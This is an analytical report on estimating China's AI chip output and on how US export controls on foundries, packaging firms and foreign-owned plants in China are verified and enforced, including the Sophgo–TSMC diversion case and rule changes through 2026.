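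### SJ Semiconductor: counting at the packaging stage

Another way to estimate output is to start with the firms that package the chips. Most high-end AI processors need 2.5D packaging, which connects the dies and memory through an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring. Few companies in mainland China can do this in volume, so one firm's accounts can cover much of the country's production.

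The largest is SJ Semiconductor, in Jiangyin, northwest of Shanghai. SMIC founded it in 2014 as a joint venture with JCET, a Chinese packaging company. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2020, and SMIC sold its 55.87% stake in 2021 for $397 million. No shareholder now controls the company. The largest, a Wuxi city fund, held 10.89% before the company's stock market listing. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) reports that China's national chip investment fund has also backed it.

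The company's listing prospectus contains more detail than either SMIC or Huawei provides. Two analysts at the brokerage Huaan Securities, 陈 and 李 (2025), in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9*, summarise it. SJ Semiconductor had about 85% of mainland China's revenue from 2.5D packaging in 2024, according to a consultancy cited in the prospectus. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 21 April 2026, as announced in SJ Semiconductor's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), and it has since published a half-year report, SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026). Together these documents show how fast its multi-chip packaging business, which includes 2.5D, has grown:

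| Period | Revenue from multi-chip packaging (million yuan) | Share of main business |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 86 | 5% |
| 2023 | 745 | 25% |
| 2024 | 2,079 | 44% |
| First half of 2025 | 1,782 | 56% |
| First half of 2026 | 1,828 | 54% |

The timing fits the growth of the Ascend line up to 2025. To estimate the number of processors from revenue, however, an analyst needs to know the price of packaging each one. At an illustrative price of 5,000 yuan, SJ Semiconductor would have packaged about 356,000 processors in six months for 1,782 million yuan, and at 3,000 yuan, 594,000. The revenue also includes work on phone chips and work for other designers.

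The prospectus doesn't name the company's biggest customer. TrendForce reports that "customer A" accounted for 40.56% of revenue in 2022 and 74.40% in the first half of 2025. Its purchases in that half-year came to about 2.36 billion yuan, more than the company earned from multi-chip packaging for all customers combined. Customer A must therefore have bought at least 580 million yuan of other services, such as adding the tiny metal bumps that connect a die to its package. That mix would suit a company that designs both AI and phone chips, as Huawei does. It is reasonable to infer that customer A is Huawei, but the accounts aren't enough to confirm it.

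The 2026 figures raise more doubt about the higher estimates. Epoch AI expects Huawei's production to almost double in 2026, yet SJ Semiconductor's revenue from multi-chip packaging rose by only 2.6% in the first half. SJ Semiconductor said core materials for this work were in short supply but didn't name them. High-bandwidth memory is an obvious candidate.

Epoch AI could still be right. The 950PR may need simpler packaging because it doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI didn't expect mass production of the 950DT until the second half. SJ Semiconductor may also have lowered its prices, or Huawei may have sent more work to rivals such as JCET. The full-year accounts should help, because a doubling of output would be hard to reconcile with a full year of flat packaging revenue.

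Packaging capacity is less likely to hold Huawei back for long. SJ Semiconductor plans to spend 4 billion yuan from its listing on a project that would add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-chip packaging. Its largest silicon interposers measure roughly 2,550 mm², about three times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, and a 300 mm wafer fits about 14 of them. If the planned capacity refers to interposer wafers and all of it went to processors with interposers of that size, it would be enough for about 2.7 million processors a year before production losses. Some of the capacity will go to phone chips, however. The company also began building two more plants in May and June 2026, at a planned cost of nearly 20 billion yuan.

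SJ Semiconductor also packages chips for foreign foundries' customers. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department fined GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, $500,000 for sending it 74 shipments of wafers, worth $17.1 million, without a licence. GlobalFoundries reported the shipments itself. Its software never checked SJ Semiconductor against the Entity List because GlobalFoundries had failed to enter it as a party to the transactions. The mistake was easier to make because SJ Semiconductor was only receiving the wafers to package them for a GlobalFoundries customer. Some of SJ Semiconductor's work therefore has no connection with SMIC's wafers, which matters to anyone trying to count Ascends.

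### Company accounts and customs data

SMIC's quarterly reports give its total capacity, wafer shipments, plant utilization, and revenue by region and product type, but no longer break down revenue by process node. Capacity is reported in 200 mm wafer equivalents and was about a million a month in late 2025. A 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25 of these, so the 45,000 advanced wafers in SemiAnalysis's estimate would make up about a tenth of the total. If SMIC moved 5,000 of them from phone chips to AI chips, the total would not change, but Huawei could gain hundreds of thousands of processors a year.

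SMIC's accounts are better for testing extreme claims. Its spending on equipment limits how quickly it can expand, and a large increase in advanced production should eventually affect its revenue per wafer and depreciation. But revenue per wafer also changes with the prices of older chips, and SMIC doesn't publish Huawei's orders. The accounts also wouldn't cover plants that Huawei's partners own.

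Chinese customs data are most useful for tracking what goes into the plants. They record imports of chipmaking machines by type and country of origin, and often by the importer's province. A sudden rise in etching machines arriving in Shanghai is a reason to look for an expanding plant there, but the data do not identify the plant or show when the machines start running.

High-bandwidth memory shares a tariff heading with ordinary memory, so an analyst using customs data would have to look for shipments with an unusually high value for their weight. Smugglers can also avoid that heading. SemiAnalysis says that some suppliers shipped the memory inside non-functional chips, which an importer could declare as processors. Routing goods through Hong Kong or another country makes their origin and final destination less certain.

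Customs data are least useful for counting finished Ascends. Wafers sent from SMIC in Shanghai to SJ Semiconductor in Jiangyin don't cross a border, and neither do processors sent from Jiangyin to Chinese data centres. Kessler expected Chinese companies to receive most or all of Huawei's 2025 production, so export figures would miss nearly all of it.

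## TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei: checking whose chips a plant makes

Huawei could build so many AI processors in 2025 partly because it had a stock of dies from TSMC, which US rules had barred from supplying it since 2020. Nobody disputes that TSMC made these dies on a 7 nm process, but its records listed the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

### How the dies reached Huawei

Sophgo is linked to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines, and designs its own processors, so an order from it would not have looked strange. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, writes that TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo. He calls Sophgo a front company that ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. He dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. Sophgo said in October 2024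 that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

That month TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B, found a die made by TSMC, and told TSMC before publishing the result. According to press reports, TSMC then informed the Commerce Department and stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November the department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips made at 7 nm or below, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

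The teardown showed that TSMC had made the die, but not which customer had ordered it. TSMC could identify the customer because a foundry has the layout of every die it makes and can compare a photograph with its files. No public record shows how the dies passed from Sophgo to Huawei, who paid for them or what Sophgo's managers knew. The public case against Sophgo rests mainly on the match between a die it ordered and one inside Huawei's processor.

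In October 2025 TechInsights reported TSMC components in the newer 910C too, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). Huawei could have been using old stock, since dies keep for years in dry storage, so the finding doesn't mean that TSMC was still supplying Huawei.

### How many dies, and how large a fine

In March 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS estimated the number of dies at more than two million. A month later, Lennart Heim of RAND told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million, close to SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 2.9 million. Moolenaar's letter gives only "millions" and cites SemiAnalysis for both the dies and the $500 million, so it isn't an independent count.

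A rough calculation supports the general scale. At an illustrative price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which hold about four million dies of 665 mm². With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 51% of the dies, or two million, would work. To produce 2.9 million working dies for the same money, TSMC would have had to charge about $7,000 per wafer or achieve a 73% yield. Huawei might also have accepted dies with a few faulty cores, which it could switch off.

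Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That figure is plausible because the maximum fine, as in the Applied Materials case, is twice the value of the transactions. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the investigation. Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026, so the Commerce Department had apparently not closed the case almost two years after the teardown. He also said TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

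### Who knows what

A die passes through several companies before anyone uses it, and each of them sees something different.

| Company | What it knows first-hand | False statement it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The chip's purpose, performance and intended buyer | None, if the designer is the one lying |
| Foundry | The process, die area, layout and number of wafers | A large processor described as a small one, or an order too big for the customer |
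| Packaging firm | How many dies go into the package, and whether high-bandwidth memory sits beside them | Harmless-looking dies combined into a powerful processor |
| Laboratory | What is inside the finished product | A die sold under another company's name |

A chip's designer knows the most about it and has the strongest reason to lie. Under US rules before 2025, more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory was a warning sign for foundries. A foundry that shipped bare wafers could estimate the number of transistors but would not see the memory, which another company added later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to be restricted. To identify those, the foundry had to rely mostly on what the customer told it.

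### The January 2025 rule, step by step

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from the end of the month. It reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging firm can check for itself whether a chip is an advanced-node logic chip. If it is, the firm must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, and a customer's assurance otherwise isn't enough.

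There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. **A trusted designer vouches for the chip.** The designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is below the legal limits. The January rule listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. It also accepted "authorised" designers, which have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, have no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agree to let the foundry report on them.
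2. **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It must do this outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attest that the transistor count of the finished package is below the limit.
3. **An approved packaging firm makes the same attestation.** The January rule listed 24 of these firms, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC itself.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The January text doesn't mention 2028, though officials presumably meant the 35 billion limit to still apply that year.

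The company estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a package contains several advanced dies, the company adds up their estimates. The result can be well above the true number, because few chips are packed that tightly throughout. If the estimate is too high, the company may instead use design software to count the transistors in the layout file.

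TSMC's first 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre. The first three chips below are invented examples and the last is Huawei's.

| 7 nm chip | Estimated transistors | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One 200 mm² die for a car's cameras | 18.2 billion | Passes |
| Two of those dies in one package | 36.4 billion | Fails, but would pass in 2029 without high-bandwidth memory |
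| One 350 mm² die | 31.9 billion | Fails on area, but passes if the layout contains, say, 24 billion |
| Ascend 910C, with two 665 mm² dies | 121 billion | Fails |

Suppose a small chip designer without approved status sends its wafers to ASE for packaging. ASE confirms that each package will hold one die and attests to a transistor count below 30 billion. TSMC can then ship the wafers without the licence that a restricted AI chip would need.

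The same rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order. Sophgo is Chinese, so it couldn't have been an approved or authorised designer, and a single Ascend die has about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. TSMC could have worked out the transistor count from the process and die area alone, without discovering Huawei's involvement or waiting for a teardown.

The transistor count also has weaknesses. A 16 nm process fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so even the largest die a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 mm², holds only 25 billion and stays under the limit. At 5 nm, any die larger than roughly 220 mm² exceeds the limit on area alone.

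A chip can also have fewer than 30 billion transistors and still be powerful enough to be restricted. US rules score performance by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. They restrict data-centre chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with at least 5.92 per square millimetre. Google says its TPU v4 has 22 billion transistors and performs 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die smaller than 600 mm². That gives a score of 4,400, or at least 7.3 per square millimetre, so the chip would be restricted. Google is an approved designer and would have to state the performance, but an unapproved designer with a similar chip could attest to the transistor count instead. The attestation would not change the chip's legal status, but it would give the foundry much less reason to look further.

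The rule adds up only the transistors inside one package, so a company could put ten packages of 29 billion transistors each on a circuit board, and each would pass.

### Reports and customer checks

A foundry that makes restricted or presumed-restricted chips for authorised designers must report to the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter. The report includes each designer's name and address, the products and the quantity sold. Foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers. Officials can use the reports to compare what several foundries sell to one designer, which no foundry could do alone.

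The foundry must also attach a questionnaire of 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer. Some are meant to expose paper companies, such as whether the customer lacks a website or has a telephone number from another country. Others cover whether the order is too large for the company, whether it is paying more than the market price, and whether its senior engineers also work for a listed organisation. If the foundry can't explain a "yes", it has to investigate before going ahead.

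Most of the questions would have been little use against Sophgo, which had a real office, engineers and products. The question about order size would have been more useful, because $500 million is a large wafer order for a young design company. But only the foundry answers the questionnaire, and it has a financial incentive to accept large orders. Officials would need to compare the answers with the customer's accounts and product sales, and ideally with a sample of the products.

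The packaging firm's attestation has a different problem, because the foundry needs it before shipping the wafers, when the package doesn't exist yet. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the main American chip trade group, called an accurate attestation at that stage "impossible". The packaging firm can attest to the planned design, but the designer might later add a second die or high-bandwidth memory. The packaging firm would then be the first to know, and the check works only if it reports the change or refuses the job. A second attestation after packaging would help, especially if officials compared it with the first.

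Companies that apply for approved status must agree to visits by US officials. The Bureau selected the first 24 packaging firms without applications, using public and government information. In its rule, the Bureau promises further contact with these firms but does not say that anyone inspected their sites before it selected them.

### The dispute of summer 2026

The January rule sets out what a foundry should presume about a chip, but it was the AI Diffusion Rule, published a day earlier, that required a licence to send restricted AI chips anywhere in the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. A foundry could still presume that a die for an unknown designer in Singapore was a restricted AI chip, but it was no longer clear that the foundry needed a licence to ship it.

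The gap attracted little public attention for a year. Then, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that companies headquartered in China needed licences for advanced AI chips, even for their subsidiaries abroad. Trade lawyers said this mostly clarified existing rules (Liu, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026). The guidance did not mention foundries. About a week later, two senators, one from each party, asked the administration to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Central News Agency, *US Senators Urge Stricter Rules on TSMC and Other Foundries*, 2026).

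In July Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. She argued that the administration had accidentally removed the licence requirement that made the foundry rule work (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Kessler had testified that a manufacturer would break US rules by supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. Warren replied that he had not confirmed that officials were enforcing the worldwide requirement, which is meant to catch such a company before anyone identifies it as a front.

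She also pointed to an FAQ that the Bureau published on 17 June. The original file name contained "fdd", apparently for Foundry Due Diligence, but the text did not address the foundry gap. Someone later renamed the file "May-31-FAQ". Politico reported the same month that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers. The original file name fits that account, although it doesn't show what the guidance would have said.

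Moolenaar, a Republican, took a milder view in an August letter. He wrote that the law had become ambiguous, but that as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. He wanted officials to confirm in writing that foundries still needed licences worldwide, or to put the requirement into a separate rule. Alper, reporting on the letter for Reuters, also described uncertainty over enforcement.

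Warren and Moolenaar could both be right. A foundry already facing a billion-dollar penalty has good reason to follow a rule even if its lawyers doubt it is binding. Neither letter identifies a shipment that the gap allowed. Warren asked for the foundries' quarterly reports and customer questionnaires since May 2025, and Moolenaar asked whether officials had found any diverted chips. The reports would be better evidence because they would show whether foundries had kept filing them, but they would not cover customers that a foundry wrongly treated as outside the rule.

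### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule settles part of this dispute by changing the requirement. It adopts an executive order's term "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of the "artificial intelligence" used in earlier rules. It formally cancels the worldwide licence requirement but keeps or restores it for several groups of countries, including China and Russia. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

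If a chip's designer is in any of these places, or has its ultimate parent there, the foundry and packaging firm can no longer use the transistor count to overcome the presumption. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) explains that this restriction is meant to stop Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI processor into chips that each fall below the limit (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

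| Where the designer is based | Before 19 November | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| China, with a Chinese parent | Transistor count only | None; needs a licence |
| Singapore, with a local parent | Approved status or transistor count | Approved status only |
| Taiwan, with a local parent | Approved or authorised status, or transistor count | The same |

A Chinese designer therefore needs a licence for any logic chip that a foreign foundry makes for it at 16/14 nm or below, including a small phone or car chip. This goes much further than Sophgo's case required, since the old transistor count would already have caught an Ascend die. But it does cover designers that split a processor between packages, and AI chips with few transistors.

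The rule depends more on knowing who owns the designer. Foundries are supposed to check for direct or indirect Chinese control, but a front company would try to hide it. If the company is in Taiwan and qualifies as authorised, its own datasheet can overcome the presumption without anyone counting transistors. The quarterly reports and questionnaire are then the main protection against a false datasheet.

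That route is due to narrow soon. Authorised designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December. After that, a designer remains authorised for only 180 days from its application, so one that applies on the last day has until 29 June 2027 to win approval. The Bureau expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers to the 33 already on the list.

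### The burden on small designers and foundries

The main objection to the rules is that they treat thousands of ordinary chips as suspected AI processors. Large designers have approved status, but small ones often don't, and 이 reports that small designers were the main users of the transistor count. A Singapore start-up whose chip has five billion transistors must now get onto a US government list or apply for a licence, even though anyone with the layout can see that the chip is small. Foundries and packaging firms may lose its orders. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are Korean, so the change matters in South Korea as well as in Taiwan.

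The Semiconductor Industry Association had objected to the easier version of the rule in March 2025. It asked the Bureau to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, or at least those with neither high-bandwidth memory nor a direct connection to another die. It also wanted an exemption for wafers that several designers share to make prototypes, and would accept a limit of 600 dies or ten wafers per customer. A typical batch contains a few hundred dies of each design. The association also asked the Bureau not to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the plant process the wafer evenly.

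The Bureau's estimate of the paperwork looks low. It expected 375 more licence applications a year, and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which is hardly enough time to check a company's owners, address, managers and payments.

Supporters can reply that the work falls mostly on a few large foundries, which already know their customers and would have to check them anyway. The rule also exempts the designers that account for most advanced production. Some delay for a start-up is a minor harm compared with two or three million dies reaching Huawei. A designer can also avoid repeated checks by applying once for approval, provided it doesn't have a Chinese parent.

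This is a good argument for the January rule, but a weaker argument for removing the transistor count altogether in November. The count is the part of the system that depends least on trusting the customer. Officials could restore it for designers in Singapore and the other four added countries, with a limit of ten billion transistors per package and attestations before and after packaging. At 7 nm, that would allow dies of up to about 110 mm², a sixth the size of Huawei's. A buyer could still try to build a large AI system from many small chips, so the foundry would also need to limit the total quantity. The prototype exemption is easier to justify because 600 dies are far too few for a large data centre, though they could help a restricted company test a design before making it elsewhere.

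The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, Morrison Foerster notes, but the rule is already in force.

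## Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants in China: permission tied to inspection

Foreign companies own several of the largest chip plants in China and don't deny that some of the chips made there are advanced. Of South Korea's two big memory makers, Samsung makes NAND flash storage in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. TSMC makes 16 and 28 nm chips in Nanjing. Until the end of 2025, the United States let these plants receive American machines without a licence for each sale. In exchange, the owners had to explain which machines they wanted and why, keep records and let American officials into the plants.

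### What a validated end-user promised

The Commerce Department created the validated end-user scheme in 2007 for buyers in China and India. SMIC was among the first five companies it approved. A validated end-user receives agreed goods under one general authorisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what an applicant must provide:

- every name it does business under and every address in the country
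- its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments or armed forces
- each item it wants, with technical specifications, the purpose and the address where it will be used
- a description of its record-keeping
- a signed promise to obey the conditions and admit US officials for on-site reviews

A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce must vote unanimously to approve a company or add an item, but can remove either by majority vote, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

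The conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation mostly concern the goods. In China, the company may use them only for civil purposes, at its own plant or one it can show it effectively controls, and may not pass them on without permission. Companies that re-export goods to the plant from third countries must report the quantities and values every February. Officials can ask to see the records, including on site. The regulation doesn't require the company to report how many wafers the plant makes, or on which process.

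Other conditions came closer to that. *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, mentions advance US approval of customers, technology protection requirements, and "roadmaps", presumably plans for future products. The release gives no details, so outsiders cannot judge how strict these conditions were.

The best-known authorisations date from October 2023, when US officials widened the terms for Samsung and SK Hynix. According to the Federal Register notice (2023), Samsung's plant in Xi'an could receive any item covered by US export rules that it needed to develop or make NAND, and SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi could do the same for DRAM. The only exception was extreme ultraviolet equipment and its parts, software and technology.

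The notice sets no limit on the number of wafers or layers, so Samsung could have gone far beyond the 128-layer threshold for advanced NAND without breaking the published terms. The published limits were at least easy to check, because an extreme ultraviolet machine is about the size of a bus, and a plant that switched from NAND to processors would need different machines and have different customers.

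### Inherited plants and local partners

The list of validated end-users identified plants by company and often by street address, so it could become outdated when a plant changed hands. In August 2025 it still showed the Dalian plant under Intel's name, although Intel had sold the plant to SK Hynix earlier that year (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Intel had agreed to the sale in 2020 and kept making wafers there until the final stage of the sale closed. In Wuxi, a merger between two SK Hynix subsidiaries left an extra entry on the list, which officials removed in November 2023, according to Visual Compliance. Outdated entries matter because an inspector has to know which company's promises apply to the machines in a plant.

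Permission is harder to settle when a plant has a local partner. SK Hynix also has a separate foundry venture in Wuxi with a local state investor. Under the regulation, a validated company could use its goods at a shared plant only if it could demonstrate effective control. A sale of shares could therefore put a plant outside the terms even if no machine moved. 권 (2026) reports in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* that SK Hynix recently denied planning to sell shares in its packaging business in Chongqing. An industry expert quoted there thought US officials might disapprove of such a sale.

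### An end-use check, from request to visit

Most American inspections in China are end-use checks, which apply to exported goods of all kinds. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how they work. Specialists at the Bureau study shipping records, licences and intelligence reports, choose a shipment and ask an export control officer to visit the buyer. The officer confirms that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as intended. A specialist then proposes a rating, which a supervisor reviews:

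| Rating | Meaning | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer complies fully | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of misuse or diversion | An investigative lead and a place on a watch list |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the company restricted access | A place on a watch list |

Under a 2004 understanding, the Chinese commerce ministry must agree to each visit an officer makes to a plant in mainland China. It normally arranges the visit and sends its own officials along, so the plant always has notice.

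Since October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, the Commerce Department starts the process of putting the company on its Unverified List. A listed company can't use licence exceptions, and must sign a statement before it receives even goods that need no licence. After 60 more days without a check, the department moves to put the company on the Entity List. In April 2025 the department added 18 organisations in China and five other countries to the Unverified List because it could not confirm their legitimacy and reliability through checks, Export Compliance Daily reports. A validated plant that refused a review would also have broken its signed promise.

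The Inspector General's audit gives the number of checks made after shipment to mainland China and Hong Kong. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks | One check per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 exports |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

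The ratio understates the system's strength because the total includes ordinary goods that nobody would want to inspect. The jump in 2023 is consistent with the new deadline, though the end of China's pandemic restrictions probably helped too. The figures don't show how many of the checks took place at chip plants.

The United States had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to the findings of a bill reposted on congress.wiki. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and officers posted abroad did about 88% of them. If there were 11 officers all year, each did an average of about 147 checks, or nearly three a week, often in several countries. The Bureau asked Congress for 18 more officers in its 2026 budget, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

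The auditors found that even when the Bureau ordered a check, it did not always complete it or act on the result. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in its tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and the other 76 had missed the Bureau's deadlines for review. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases specialists had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the watch list, and in five they had not opened an investigative lead. The system can't send reminders, and managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. The Bureau accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

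The 23 missed checks covered goods worth $1.75 million in total, an average of about $76,000 per check. A single immersion lithography machine costs tens of millions of dollars, so none of the missed checks can have been for one. The audit is better evidence of poor follow-up across the Bureau than of a failure at any chip plant.

### What a visitor can establish in a day

An officer with a list of serial numbers can check whether the machines are at the declared address and whether they appear to be in use. In a large plant, the officer will have time to check only a sample. Suppose a plant has 1,000 controlled machines and the owner has secretly moved ten of them. If the officer checks 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 26%. To raise that chance to 95%, the officer would have to check about 260.

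The other claims about a plant are harder to settle on one visit:

| Claim | What a visitor can establish in a day | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Who receives the visitors and signs the records | Side agreements, and who directs production the rest of the year |
| Process | Whether forbidden machines are in the rooms on show | Which process the plant ran last month |
| Volume | Floor space, empty rooms, a rough count of machines | Wafers started, yield, changes since the last visit |
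| Customers | Names in the order files | Orders missing from the files |
| Destination | Where recent shipments went first | Where the chips went after that |

A memory plant is easier to check than a foundry because it makes a few standard products in huge numbers. A laboratory can buy a NAND chip and count its layers. But Samsung also makes NAND in South Korea, so a chip from a shop doesn't show what its Xi'an plant can make. An inspector could find out by taking a sample from the line or by comparing the plant's production logs with its purchases of gases and other materials. The logs would also cover the days when no inspector was there.

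No visit of this kind can show what the plant's engineers have learned, or where they will work next.

### From standing approval to yearly licences

On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian from the list as of 31 December. TSMC's Nanjing plant, which the rule did not name, lost its status on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

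The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) justified the decision on commercial grounds, saying that foreign companies had a privilege no American-owned plant in China had. The department did not accuse the plants of breaking their conditions. The Bureau planned to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

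In the revocation rule, the department predicted 1,000 more licence applications a year. Taiwan's economy ministry said the change would make the Nanjing plant's operations less predictable, Fortune (2025) reported, although the plant is a small part of TSMC's business. In the last days of December, the department eased the problem by granting annual licences. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix had received theirs for 2026, according to The Standard. TSMC confirmed its own licence in a statement quoted in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025). The licence lets suppliers ship controlled goods to Nanjing without each needing a separate one.

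An annual licence gives officials more power over the equipment entering a plant, because they can compare a year's list of machines and parts with what the plant already has and refuse anything that looks like growth. It may give them less information about what the plant makes. Validated end-users had published duties to keep records and admit visitors, whereas US law keeps the terms of individual licences confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the customer approvals, roadmaps and on-site reviews are still required.

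It is also unclear how strictly the department is applying its ban on upgrades. In August, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 to upgrade existing lines. In October, Samsung confirmed to Reuters that it was modernising its plant in close contact with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). Officials may be licensing more than they announced, or they may accept some of this work as maintenance.

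Whether an upgrade to a NAND plant counts as maintenance or expansion depends on whether capacity is measured in wafers or in data stored. If a plant rebuilds a line from 128 layers to 236 and processes the same number of wafers, each wafer can hold up to 84% more data, assuming the memory cells stay the same size. A memory maker has to keep making such changes to lower its cost per gigabyte, so a plant held at one process gradually becomes uncompetitive.

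### Dalian and the plants in New York

An empty cleanroom at SK Hynix's plant in Dalian has made the question urgent. The company built the room in 2023 and argues that filling it with machines would not add capacity. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes how the dispute became tied to an investment in the United States. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, wanted to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and planned to pay for them partly by making more NAND, and more advanced NAND, in Dalian.

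Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August and rewrote the licence applications with the department's help. At a meeting in late October, Jeffrey Kessler reportedly stuck to the policy against expansion, but his department had still not formally refused the licence. The Treasury would also have had to waive its restrictions on American investment in China, and it was waiting for Commerce to decide.

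The facts favor the department's case about the room. A visitor could confirm in minutes that it was empty, and filling it would let the plant process more wafers. SK Hynix can reply that it built the room under the older, looser terms. A promise to build in New York is irrelevant to both points and would not make the Dalian plant easier to inspect.

On 4 December Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan because the licence was taking too long, according to 권. Solidigm said only that it was considering various options and had not decided. By 9 December, with three weeks left on the current licences, neither Samsung nor SK Hynix was reported to have permission to bring in equipment for 2027.

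The MATCH Act, as it stands in the pending defence bill, would exempt these plants from its new controls. *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외* (홍, 2026) explains that the exemption covers plants that exist when the law takes effect, if the company's headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China and other countries of concern. Officials can check this from company records without a site visit. But the exemption would not replace the annual licence or cover new buildings. Machines for an empty room in an old building could well restart the Dalian argument.

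### Seoul, Washington and Beijing

The owners and the South Korean government can fairly describe these plants as the most transparent advanced chip plants in China. The owners gave US officials lists of machines and agreed to visits, while SMIC's most advanced plant is known mainly from teardowns and leaks. Samsung and SK Hynix also have large businesses in the United States, which they would put at risk by cheating. If they can't buy American machines, they may turn to Chinese toolmakers, who don't report to Washington. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) makes a broader case for treating Seoul as a partner. The weakness of the transparency argument is that the evidence went to US officials and not to the public, so outsiders have to trust that the officials looked at it. The audit of end-use checks gives some reason to doubt that they did.

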